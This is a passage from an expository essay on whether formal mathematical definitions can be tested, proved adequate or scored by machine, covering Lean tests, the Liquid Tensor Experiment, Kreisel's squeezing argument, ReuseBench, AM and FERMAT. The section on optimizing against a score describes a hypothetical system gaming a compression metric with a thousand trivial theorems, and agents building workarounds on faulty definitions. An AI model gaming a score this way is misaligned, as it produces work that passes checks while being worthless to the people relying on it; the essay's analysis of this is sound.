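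For some blanks, passing the checker is enough. In another of Comparator's examples, the solver has to give a number greater than 37 and can answer 38. That condition captures everything the challenger wanted. Passing is not enough when the challenger also wanted something the condition doesn't capture, such as a useful concept or an explanation.

Maynard wanted an explanation in both of the year's most famous cases. He told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem had been about the human understanding behind the answer as well as the answer. Hindustan Times reports that he said of the Riemann Hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Nobody has stated that request formally, so it cannot be put in a challenge file.

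## The reply that a definition can be tested or proved adequate

People can write down many of the things they expect of a definition, even though they can't put "explain why it is true" in a challenge file. If a definition of "prime" is right, then 7 is prime, 1 is not, and every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. A proof checker can confirm each of these statements. So perhaps people can test definitions, as programmers test code, or even prove that a definition captures what they meant.

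### From examples to characterizations

The function double from the first Lean example should return n + n. Suppose someone types n · n instead. Checking that double 2 = 4 does not reveal the mistake, but checking that double 3 = 6 does, because 3 · 3 = 9. But for any finite list of examples, some wrong function passes them all. For instance, 2n + (n − 2)(n − 3) gives the right answers for 2 and 3, but it gives 4 instead of 2 when n is 1.

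Cases that a definition should exclude are just as useful. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) found two errors that such checks would have exposed. They were studying autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, and their test set had 186 textbook problems with reference translations. One problem concerns zero divisors, which are elements p such that p · q = 0 for some nonzero q. The reference translation used the condition that p divides 0 instead, which is true of every element, since p · 0 = 0. Testing p = 1 would have exposed the error, because 1 divides 0 but is not a zero divisor. The other problem is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never an integer. Its reference translation used the sum of n copies of 1/(n + 2), which is n/(n + 2). For positive n that isn't an integer either, so the statement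 was true for a trivial reason.

Lean accepted both references. In the same study, it accepted 111 of the 186 translations the model DeepSeek V4-Pro produced on the first attempt. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that 16 of those 111 differed in meaning from the reference, and in two of the 16, the error was in the reference.

A theorem that the definition is expected to satisfy can test infinitely many cases at once. For example, doubling should satisfy double(m + n) = double m + double n for all m and n. Neither of the wrong functions above satisfies this equation, but a function that triples its input does. The result also depends on which theorem is chosen, since Prime\* satisfies Euclid's lemma but not unique factorization.

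One can also compare a definition with an independent one. Doubling, for example, can be defined as writing a 0 at the end of a number's binary form, so that 11 (3) becomes 110 (6). A proof that this definition always agrees with the original is good evidence for both, since someone who typed the wrong symbol in one is unlikely to have made a matching mistake in the other. The proof is not conclusive, because both definitions could leave out the same thing, which was Gödel's worry about the early definitions of computability.

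The strongest test is a characterization theorem, which shows that only one candidate meets the stated conditions. Suppose f(m + n) = f(m) + f(n) for all m and n, and f(1) = 2. Then f(0) = f(0 + 0) = f(0) + f(0), so f(0) = 0. Since f(n + 1) = f(n) + f(1) = f(n) + 2, f rises by 2 at every step, so f(n) = 2n. No wrong definition can pass this test, even one designed to deceive, but a person still has to agree that the two conditions describe doubling.

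### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The best-known use of such tests followed a challenge that Peter Scholze issued in 2020. He asked for a formal proof of a theorem about condensed sets that he and Clausen had proved, and which he thought might be his most important. He had struggled to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists in what became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and they finished in July 2022. The theorem is that, whenever 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1,

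Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here S is a profinite set, a kind of totally disconnected space, and M_p′(S) is a space of measures on it. V is a p-Banach space, a complete vector space whose norm satisfies ‖av‖ = |a|ᵖ‖v‖. Ext¹ classifies the ways of building a larger object out of two given ones, and the higher Ext groups generalize this. For example, two copies of the two-element group can form either their product or the cyclic group with four elements, so Ext¹ of the two-element group with itself has two elements.

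It is easy to prove by accident that something is zero. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, a post by Topaz, recalls that after finishing the proof the contributors joked that they might have defined Ext to be zero everywhere. A reader could not easily rule this out, because the statement depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib. The contributors therefore published a folder of examples for readers who knew little Lean. It contains every kind of test described above:

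- **Real numbers.** The files prove that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least one. They also prove that any other such field matches the reals in exactly one way. The rational numbers fail this test, since the rationals whose square is below 2 have no least upper bound among the rationals.
- **Measures.** The main definition builds M_p(S) from finite approximations to S. The contributors also defined measures as continuous linear functions μ from the continuous functions on S to the real numbers. They required a bound on Σ|μ(Vᵢ)|ᵖ that holds for every way of cutting S into finitely many suitable pieces Vᵢ, where μ(Vᵢ) is the value on the function that is 1 on Vᵢ and 0 elsewhere. They proved that the two definitions give the same object.
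- **p-Banach spaces.** Besides proving the expected properties, they showed that the sequences for which Σ|aᵢ|ᵖ is finite form such a space. Without an example, the theorem might have been about nothing, like Paulson's widgets.
- **Ext.** They proved that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n, where ℤ/n is the cyclic group with n elements. Topaz calls this the first exercise in the book. It shows that Ext is not always zero.

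They also proved a characterization of Ext. The groups Ext⁰, Ext¹, Ext² and so on form a linked sequence that begins with the ordinary maps between two objects. The characterization is that any map from this starting point into another linked sequence of the same kind extends to the whole sequence in exactly one way. If two constructions have this property and the same starting point, each has a unique map to the other, and these maps must undo each other. So the constructions agree, and a mistaken definition of Ext could not have the property.

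Topaz mentions another worry, that a mistake might have made all condensed abelian groups trivial. The theorem would then hold even if Ext were defined perfectly. Two of the examples together rule this out. The condensed group made from V assigns to each S the continuous functions from S to V. If S is a single point, these functions are the elements of V, and the space of sequences has many nonzero elements.

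The contributors had written down some of these requirements before the definitions existed. Commelin and Topaz (2023) describe in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* how the contributors could put a placeholder where the definition of Ext belonged, state the properties it should have, and let others use those properties immediately. When the contributors later had to extend Ext from single objects to sequences of objects, any proof that used only the stated properties still worked.

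Commelin and Topaz write that nobody can prove that a mental model matches a written one, and they do not claim to have proved their definitions adequate. They call their method abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. For example, if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. This method lets a reader check a few short examples instead of thousands of definitions, and leave the proof to Lean. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) considers it a limitation that, even with documentation and test cases, the reader has to infer what the proof is about.

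How good the inference is depends partly on who wrote the definitions. Commelin and Topaz think that a subtle mistake in Ext would be rare in practice, because an honest mathematician writes a formal proof with the intended objects in mind. That reason is weaker when an AI system writes the definitions. The tests also use terms, such as "continuous" and "field", that rest on further definitions. Topaz tells sceptical readers that they can follow these down to Lean's axioms, but they would still have to understand what they found.

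### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Some philosophers think we can prove that a formal definition matches an informal notion. Their standard example comes from a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel. According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), Kreisel's argument still plays a role in debates about logical validity.

Informally, a sentence is valid if its logical form makes it true, whatever its other words mean and whatever it is about. "If there is someone whom everyone loves, then everyone loves someone" is valid. The converse is not valid, because it becomes false when we replace people with whole numbers and "loves" with "is smaller than". Every number is smaller than some number, but no number is larger than every number.

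Formally, a sentence is valid if it is true in every model, where a model is a set of objects with an interpretation of the words. But set theorists also talk about all sets at once, and there is no set of all sets, so a sentence might be true in every model and yet false of the whole universe of sets. Such a sentence would then be valid by the formal definition but not in the informal sense.

Write Val(φ) for "φ is informally valid", M(φ) for "φ is true in every model" and D(φ) for "φ has a proof in a standard system of first-order logic". The argument runs:

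1. If D(φ), then Val(φ). The axioms are informally valid, and each rule leads from valid sentences to valid ones.
2. If Val(φ), then M(φ). If φ is false in some model, that model is a counterexample, so φ is not valid.
3. If M(φ), then D(φ). This is Gödel's completeness theorem.
4. Therefore Val(φ) if and only if M(φ).

This is called a "squeezing argument" because it squeezes the informal notion between two formal ones that turn out to be the same. The argument also removes the worry about sets. If a sentence is true in every model, it has a proof (step 3), so it is informally valid (step 1) and therefore true of all sets.

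*From foundations to applications* (2026) explains that Kreisel wanted to show the informal concept has a sharp boundary. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, argues more generally that even when we learn a concept from rough explanations and a few examples, it can be completely determinate which things fall under it.

The first two steps are the weak point because they are claims about an informal notion, not theorems. Timothy Chow makes this objection in a mailing-list post, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016). He argues that we can use mathematics to study any precisely defined collection that lies between the two bounds, but to conclude anything about the informal concept, we have to affirm that it lies between them too, and that part of the "proof" is not mathematical.

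People do reject these premises. In standard logic, "if it is raining and not raining, then the moon is made of cheese" has a proof. Some logicians deny that it is valid because the conclusion has nothing to do with the premise, so they reject step 1. Others count "all bachelors are unmarried" as valid because of what the words mean. But the sentence is false in a model that interprets "bachelor" as "husband", so step 2 fails on their use of "valid". *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* concludes that arguments like Kreisel's do not capture a single informal notion of validity. That seems right, since accepting the premises partly decides which notion one is talking about.

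The argument is still useful to someone who has a particular notion in mind. It replaces a hard question, whether two concepts always coincide, with two easier ones about whether one implies the other. But it works only if a theorem supplies step 3. Second-order logic, which can refer to every set of objects as Boolos's short proof did, has no such theorem because it has no complete set of rules that a machine could check.

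### Church's thesis from axioms

Church's proposal about computability, now called Church's thesis, amounts to the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by following rules. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, took up Gödel's suggestion of starting from axioms. They used three postulates about algorithms and a requirement about basic operations. In outline, they are:

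- **Steps.** An algorithm passes through a sequence of states, and each state determines the next.
- **Abstract states.** A state consists of objects with some functions and relations on them. The algorithm can use those functions and relations, but what the objects are made of makes no difference.
- **Bounded exploration.** There is a fixed, finite list of expressions whose values determine what changes at each step.
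- **Basic operations.** At the start, apart from the input, the algorithm has only elementary arithmetic available.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of a and b is an example. It repeatedly replaces the larger number with the difference between the two until they are equal. Starting with 18 and 12 gives the pairs (18, 12), (6, 12) and (6, 6), so the answer is 6. Each step depends only on the values of a, b, a − b and b − a and on which of a and b is larger, however big the numbers are.

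The derivation begins with the first three postulates. The algorithm's next step can depend only on the expressions in the list, and not on what the objects are made of, so it depends only on which expressions have equal values. (Comparisons such as "a is larger than b" count as expressions with the value true or false.) A finite list allows only finitely many patterns of equal values. For each pattern, the algorithm makes a fixed, finite set of changes, which can be described with the same expressions. So a finite table of the form "if this pattern holds, make these changes" reproduces the algorithm step by step. Gurevich calls such a table an abstract state machine.

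The last requirement ensures that everything available at the start is computable. Since each step makes only finitely many changes, a Turing machine can keep track of them and carry out the table's instructions. Without the last requirement, the conclusion would be false, because an algorithm could start with an infinite list of which programs eventually stop and look up the answer there, though no Turing machine can compute that list.

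A proof checker could verify this derivation, but someone has to accept that the postulates describe every calculation a person could carry out. Bounded exploration plays the same role as Turing's observation that a person takes in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and anyone who doubted one would have reason to doubt the other. Bounded exploration also excludes processes that do unlimited work in a single step. Excluding them is reasonable for a person calculating with a pencil, but it is a decision about what "algorithm" means.

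In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith argues that, in a sense, we can informally prove the thesis, and admits that this is very much a minority view. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a proof. The result is useful even to people who wouldn't call it a proof, because a critic now has to say which of the four conditions fails.

### Correct definitions that are hard to use

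Even an undoubtedly adequate definition can cause trouble in a formal library. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, write that structuring definitions is the hardest part of formalizing a theory. Contributors to Mathlib often write a definition, try to prove standard theorems with it, and revise it when the proofs become unwieldy.

Graded rings are a good example. Polynomials such as 5x² and 3x have degrees, and multiplying one of degree i by one of degree j gives one of degree i + j. Suppose a library gives each degree its own type. Then (x · y) · z has the type for degree (i + j) + k, and x · (y · z) has the type for degree i + (j + k). The two degrees are equal, but Lean does not treat their types as the same without a proof, so it rejects the equation (x · y) · z = x · (y · z) before anyone can try to prove it. The contributors got round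 this by pairing each element with its degree.

Matroids, which generalize independent vectors to other kinds of sets, posed a similar problem. Mathematicians constantly delete elements from matroids, and under the obvious definition, which makes the underlying set a type, each deletion would produce an object of a new type. Mathlib instead makes the underlying set part of a larger fixed type, so users have to keep proving that things belong to the set. For convenience, its definition also includes both the independent sets and the largest independent sets, although either determines the other.

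No mathematician would call the rejected versions wrong. Proving theorems exposed a practical fault, and the contributors had to weigh one inconvenience against another.

### ReuseBench

*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems write definitions that are both faithful and convenient enough for later work. Its benchmark, ReuseBench, covers eight theories, most of them from textbooks, including Markov chains, error-correcting codes and the price of anarchy in game theory. It has 102 definitions and 410 later statements, arranged in five layers from basic properties to research results.

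Five models each formalized the definitions for every theory twice. Another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried to state the later results in Lean using those definitions. It reported each time it had to revise a definition, build a wrapper around it or state a result unfaithfully. A set of definitions passed only if none of the later statements needed such a workaround.

The models worked from either the textbook's own words or a clarified version in which Pan and colleagues had spelled out edge cases and unstated assumptions. Each percentage below is based on 16 sets of definitions.

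| Model | Passed, textbook wording | Passed, clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 87.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 43.8% |
| Average | 40% | 77.5% |

For three of the eight theories, none of the ten attempts based on the textbook's wording passed. Basic properties did not reveal all the problems. With that wording, 6.4 percent of the basic properties needed a workaround, compared with 11 to 15 percent of the statements in each later layer.

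Pan and colleagues also asked whether a model could predict which sets would pass. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 80 sets, of which 50 were good, so always answering "yes" would have been right about 62 percent of the time. Given only the definitions, the model was right 65 percent of the time. Given the basic properties as well, stated in Lean without proofs, it was right 85 percent of the time. Stating those properties and running the judge five times cost 48 cents per set, about 11 percent of the $4.32 it cost to formalize the definitions. Adding more advanced statements did not improve accuracy further.

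Most of that gain came from rejecting fewer good definitions. Given only the definitions, the judge rejected 21 of the 30 bad sets by majority vote, but also 18 of the 50 good ones. When it was also given the basic properties, it flagged 73 percent of the bad sets, or about 22 of 30, so it would still have accepted about eight.

The study has other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the definitions, reported the workarounds and served as the judge, so its blind spots could affect all three. People audited 20 of the reported problems and found that each reflected a real defect or a poor choice. The audit suggests that false alarms are uncommon, but it doesn't measure how many problems the agent missed. The improvement from clarified wording also partly reflects hindsight, because Pan and colleagues adjusted the wording knowing the later statements. Someone starting a new theory would not know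 which edge cases would matter.

Finally, the agent only had to state the later results, not prove them, and a definition can be wrong without preventing anyone from stating a theorem.

### A missing condition in a logic textbook

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report such an error. They used AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, to translate a logic textbook by Jean Gallier into about 85,000 lines of Lean. One of the book's definitions lists the rules of a proof system. One rule, simplified, is that if the assumptions Γ prove A(y), they also prove that A(x) holds for every x. The rule has the side condition that y must not appear in Γ, since otherwise y is not an arbitrary object.

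The condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without it, we can assume "y is even", prove "y is even" from that assumption, and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because people are free to define an unsound proof system and may want to study one. The project's own checks, which included a search for counterexamples, did not catch the error either.

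The problem appeared only when an agent tried to prove a later theorem. The agent failed repeatedly on the cases that involved this rule, and could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the dependencies and found the missing condition. Elsewhere, agents that inherited a faulty definition built workarounds on top of it, so people had to undo a chain of later results.

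Such repairs took a lot of human effort. The experts spent about six person-months on the project, dealt with more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30 percent of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The models they used were not the strongest available by late 2026, so newer ones might need less help. But a failed proof attempt would still be ambiguous. A proof that the expected theorem is false would be much clearer evidence, so it makes sense to look for one whenever an attempt gets stuck.

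### Who chooses the tests

Even a clear failure shows only that the definition and the expectation conflict, not which one to change. When the picture frame violated Euler's formula, mathematicians could either change the definition of "polyhedron" or, like Lhuilier, correct the formula.

People can also overlook the test that matters, just as they left requirements out of the specifications for sorting and for the Wi-Fi handshake. A characterization theorem doesn't prevent such omissions, because it shows that only one definition meets the stated conditions, and those conditions may be incomplete.

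AI systems can suggest tests and run far more of them than people would. In the two recent studies, though, the later results came from books and papers by people who already understood the subject. Similarly, Topaz and his colleagues knew what Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) should be because it is a standard exercise. When a concept is new, there are no standard exercises for it, but people can still check that its definition is consistent and that something satisfies it. They can't test whether the definition is adequate by comparing it with an earlier notion, because there isn't one.

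## The reply that a machine can score the worth of a definition

A definition with no earlier notion to match can still be fruitful, and some researchers think a program could measure how fruitful it is. If so, a machine could invent thousands of definitions, score them and keep the best, and people would not have to judge each one. The simplest proposal is to measure how much a definition shortens the rest of the theory.

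### Compression

Suppose a pattern of 20 symbols occurs 10 times in a collection of proofs. Writing it out every time takes 200 symbols. If we give it a one-symbol name, the definition takes 21 symbols, 20 for the pattern and one for the name, and the ten uses take one symbol each. The total is 31, so the definition saves 169 symbols. Naming a two-symbol pattern that occurs three times saves nothing, because the total is 6 symbols either way.

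Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a formula for this. The utility of a definition A for a collection C is

U(A) = cost(C) − cost(A) − cost(C rewritten using A),

where cost is the number of symbols or a similar measure of size. In the example, U = 200 − 21 − 10 = 169. The formula comes from Stitch, a system that finds reusable pieces of code in a set of programs.

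Utility can distinguish between definitions that a proof checker accepts equally. Prime\*, the definition of "prime" that includes 1, is four symbols shorter than the usual one because it omits "and p > 1". But every theorem that fails for 1 then needs an exception of about the same length. Once the collection contains two such theorems, the usual definition makes the total length shorter.

Barkeshli and colleagues also propose a score for theorems. Let l(P) be the length of the shortest statement of a theorem P. The complexity of a proof is the total length of all the statements in it, and m(P) is the complexity of the simplest proof of P. The efficiency of P is

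E(P) = m(P) / l(P).

A theorem that takes 50 symbols to state and at least 5,000 to prove has an efficiency of 100. Anyone who quotes it replaces a long argument with a short statement. Efficiency rises when a definition shortens the statement but falls when the definition shortens only the proof. Efficiency is therefore a poor guide to auxiliary definitions such as the energy of a graph partition, which exists only to shorten a proof.

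Theorems that hardly anyone needs can also have high efficiency. For example, a statement of the trillionth decimal digit of π fits on one line, and nobody knows a short proof of it. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that no program can compute these scores over all possible mathematics. A program can compute them over a finite collection of known results, but then a theorem's score depends on what people already know.

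The best evidence for compression as a score is how much of it mathematicians use. Writing one million takes seven digits in decimal notation, but a million symbols in the most basic notation for arithmetic, which only has a symbol for "the next number after". Definitions built on other definitions can save far more. The longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 had about 600 lines, and would have about 10¹⁰⁴ if written using only Lean's basic terms. Barkeshli and colleagues think human mathematics lies mostly in regions where nested definitions compress this well, and suggest that AI systems should look for such regions.

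Nesting also makes definitions easier to find. By their rough estimate, finding a pattern of size c in a collection of size N takes time proportional to N · bᶜ, where b is the effective number of options at each step. Even if b is only 2, a pattern of size 40 takes about a million times as long to find as one of size 20. A machine that names small patterns and then looks for patterns among the names can avoid most of this work. However, each new name gives a prover one more thing to try at every step.

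They write that, unlike in most AI tasks, nobody knows which objective to optimize for creating abstractions, and that how to reward a system for creating them is an open research problem.

### AM and its critics

Researchers have been trying to program a sense of what is interesting since the 1970s. Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some rules suggested what to try next. One of these, to look at extreme cases, led AM from divisors to numbers with very few of them. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, a definition that excludes 1 because it has only one divisor. Other rules scored each discovery for usefulness and "interestingness", and AM added the concepts it discovered to its vocabulary.

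The discoveries eventually stopped. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute this to AM's failure to find new heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up. They attribute its early success to the way it represented concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. AM made new concepts by changing the code, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes often produce something meaningful. For example, making both inputs of multiplication the same gives squaring. If they are right, much of the credit belongs to Lenat's choice of language, which made scoring the concepts easier than it seemed.

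Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM*, a critique named after the program, that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were obscure. Lenat chose the starting concepts, the rules and how to represent both, so readers who cannot trace how AM reached the primes cannot rule out that his choices led it there. Dietterich (1987) wrote in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, that the exact reasons for AM's success had still not been established. Ritchie (1991) added in *Learning from am* that very little later work had built on AM, and that its behaviour had been difficult to replicate or extend.

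### FERMAT and EvoAbstract

Newer systems let a program learn the measure of interestingness. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment based on HR, a program from around 2000. FERMAT starts with a few concepts, expands them using nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and sends the conjectures to an automatic prover.

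One rule puts "there is" in front of a variable, which turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", meaning x divides y. Another rule counts the cases that satisfy a condition, which gives the number of divisors of y. Requiring that number to be 2 gives the primes.

The rules can combine in far too many ways to try them all, so FERMAT needs a measure to decide which concepts to develop. HR's measures were written by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write them as short Python programs, using a search method called EvoAbstract:

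1. The model GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best programs so far and writes new variants.
2. Each variant guides FERMAT through several runs of up to a minute. Its score is the average number of items that FERMAT finds from a fixed list.
3. In every eighth round, the model picks out useful pieces of the best programs and stores them in a library for later variants.

The number theory list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. A second list had 67 items about the finite field with 27 elements, a small number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The table gives the average number of items found per run. FunSearch is the same method without the library.

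| Measure | Number theory, starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Number theory, starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's preference for concepts built in few steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

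Starting from basic arithmetic, searches using the two evolved measures found more than twice as many items as those using any other measure. From the smallest start, they did only slightly better than searches using a plain preference for simple concepts. There is no good evidence that the library helped. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch by about 1.6 items from one start, but its results there had a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs, and it did worse from the other two. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the library sped up progress at first but later made it hard for the model to produce anything different.

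The best result covers about 13 percent of the textbook list. FERMAT reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors from the smallest starting point. It reached powers and primes when it started from basic arithmetic, but by then its collection had grown so large that it could do little with primes. In the finite field, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the answer is always zero. The language models in the experiment were old by late 2026, so newer ones might get further.

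Even with a better model, each item that FERMAT finds would score 1 if it is on the textbook list and 0 otherwise. If the textbook had left out a concept as fruitful as "prime", finding it would have scored 0. The evolved programs might still rate such a concept highly, because they use general features, such as how FERMAT built a concept and what fraction of cases satisfy it. But counting the textbook items found cannot show whether they do.

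### Rediscovering homology

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that one can define interestingness well enough to optimize it directly. They think good concepts emerge from the interplay of conjectures, proofs and counterexamples. They tested whether a system built on that idea could recover homology, the theory that explained the exceptions to Euler's formula.

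The data were surfaces divided into triangles, including spheres and tori (shaped like a ring doughnut). For each surface, the system received seven numbers: V, E and F, the ranks r₁ and r₂, and the nullities n₁ = E − r₁ and n₂ = F − r₂. The ranks count the independent boundaries of edges and of faces, and the nullities count the independent combinations of edges or faces that have no boundary. The system could combine these numbers using arithmetic and the logical symbols for "and", "implies" and "not".

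Two programs, or agents, compete. The conjecturing agent fits formulas to the data and joins them into a statement. It earns a small reward for length and a large one if the statement passes some simple checks and has a proof in Lean. The sceptical agent tries to prevent this by changing which surfaces the conjecturing agent receives. A round ends with a proof or after 50 statements.

In the experiment with only spheres and tori, one of the proved statements was

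if n₁ + 1 = F, then V − E + F ≠ 0.

On these surfaces n₂ = 1, so F = r₂ + 1, and the condition means that n₁ = r₂. In homology, the count of loops is b₁ = n₁ − r₂, so the statement is that a surface with b₁ = 0 has a nonzero V − E + F. This is weaker than Euler's formula, which gives the value 2, but it connects the two concepts.

Once the data included separate surfaces, the system proved that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁. Here b₀ is the number of pieces and b₂ is the number of enclosed regions. This result is a special case of V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

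Aggarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for spheres and tori:

| Version | Statements containing V − E + F | Statements containing b₁ | Proved statements containing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| Random noise added to the proof score | 1.15% | 1.99% | 7.84% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
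| No sceptical agent | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |
| Formula fitting alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither the proof reward nor the sceptical agent noticeably changed how often V − E + F appeared. But the proof reward seemed to help with b₁, which fits the history, since homology grew out of attempts at proof. The full system's advantage is clearest in the last column.

The inputs already contained most of the concept, though. The system received b₂ directly, because b₂ is n₂. The other two numbers, b₀ = V − r₁ and b₁ = n₁ − r₂, each take one subtraction. Seven numbers have only 21 differences, ignoring sign, so a program that listed them all would reach b₁ almost immediately. Much of the historical achievement was seeing that boundaries and their ranks were the right things to study. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this was a breakthrough and that their experiments may not fully control for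 it.

The system still had to single out b₁ as deserving more attention than the other 20 differences, and it did so only in a weak sense. About 23 of the full system's 410 statements contained b₁, and the researchers knew what to look for. The choice of examples also mattered, since adding Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with only one side, greatly increased how often homology's numbers appeared. People still made these choices, although readers, unlike Lenat's critics, can see them and measure their effect.

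### What compression leaves out

Asvin G. approaches the question from the other end, by asking what good concepts have in common. He lists five marks and says there may be more:

- **Information density.** One step with the concept settles as much as many steps without it. Solving a system of equations finds every point where two curves meet, while a geometer with a compass and straightedge needs a new construction for each pair of curves.
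- **Breadth.** The concept helps with a whole family of problems. Decimal notation makes all of arithmetic easier.
- **Decomposability.** The concept splits a hard problem into parts that people can check separately. Before the germ theory of disease, a failed treatment gave doctors no clue to the reason. Afterwards they could ask whether a bacterium was present and whether a drug killed it in the laboratory.
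- **Generativity.** The concept leads to questions that nobody could have asked before. Once people had the concept of a graph, they could ask how many colours its vertices need if neighbours must differ.
- **Transfer.** The concept connects problems from different fields. V − E + F is a count of the parts of a drawing, but it also reveals how many holes the surface underneath has.

He accepts that compression captures something, since a concept that makes the path to a solution short also provides a short description of the solution. But he objects that compression misses generativity. For example, mathematicians restated questions about primes in terms of the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which led them to ask where its value is zero, the subject of the Riemann Hypothesis. This question is natural in the new language but very awkward in the old one, so nobody would have found it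 by looking for shorter ways to write what was already known.

Under the utility formula, naming a 20-symbol pattern that occurs only once increases the total length from 20 to 22 symbols, so its utility is −2. Euler was working on one bridge problem. Scored on that problem alone, "degree" might well have had negative utility, because almost everything it shortens came later.

Barkeshli and colleagues partly allow for this. They suggest that a discovered concept should open new directions and be used often, and that one could track its use through citations. That is a reasonable measure of fruitfulness, but it may take decades to give a result, and a machine needs a score at the time it chooses between definitions.

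Counting the questions a concept raises would be quicker, but a concept can raise many questions without being worth defining. Take the numbers with exactly three sevens in their decimal digits. We can ask whether infinitely many of them are prime, or square, or the sum of two others, and so on without end. A generative concept has to raise good questions, and judging which questions are good is as hard as judging which definitions are good.

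Asvin G. doesn't attach numbers to any of his marks, but he suggests three ways machines could create concepts. Machines could extract structures that recur in many proofs, turn patterns inside a neural network into explicit definitions, or design new systems of axioms and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible. Compression already does a version of the first. He describes all three as research programs and doesn't give a working algorithm.

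### Optimizing against a score

An imperfect score can still help in choosing among definitions that people wrote for other reasons, but it becomes less reliable when a machine searches for whatever scores highest. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a system that maximizes utility also writes the proofs in its collection. It could define "three-sevens number" in 40 symbols and prove a thousand theorems of the form "70,077 is a three-sevens number". The definition would save 40,000 − 41 − 1,000 = 38,959 symbols. Every proof would pass the checker, but the collection would be worthless.

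Milder versions of this happened in both recent systems. FERMAT's best measures scored the concept "equals" too highly because it is useful at the beginning, so the system produced too many redundant or empty statements. The homology system produced a long statement containing both V − E + F and b₁, with a valid proof. But its premises required b₁ to be both 0 and 2, which is impossible for any surface, so any conclusion would have followed.

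If people have already settled on the right statement, a valid proof of it is exactly what they want, so a stronger search for proofs does no harm unless it finds a bug in the checker. But when a machine searches for definitions with a high score for worth, a stronger search is also better at finding definitions that score high and are worth little.

One remedy is to compute the score on material the system did not write, such as theorems people already cared about. The textbook list does this for FERMAT, but the score then depends on what people chose to include in the textbook. Barkeshli and colleagues propose confirming a system's choice of discoveries with independent criteria, including human evaluation. That is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim that the machine could do the selecting.

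### Rediscovery as evidence

Both teams tested their systems on concepts that mathematicians already valued, because they could not otherwise tell whether the systems had succeeded. FERMAT found about five times as many textbook items with its best measures as with random choices, so those measures capture something about what people have found worth defining.

This does not show that they would recognise a good concept that nobody knows. FERMAT's score counts only the textbook items a measure leads to, so a measure that led to 24 of them and ten other items would score the same as one that led to 24 and ten thousand others. In a search for unknown concepts, somebody would have to sort through those others. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the measures, had also almost certainly been trained on text about primes and divisibility. The homology system avoids this second problem because it produces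 conjectures by fitting formulas, but its inputs were much closer to the answer.

In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR produced a concept that was new to him, which is rare for such programs. It defined what he called refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their own divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. Colton later learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined the same numbers in 1990, so HR had picked out a concept that two mathematicians had independently thought worth a paper. But finding a concept that interests mathematicians is much easier than finding one as fruitful as homology, and nobody has built a large theory on refactorable numbers.

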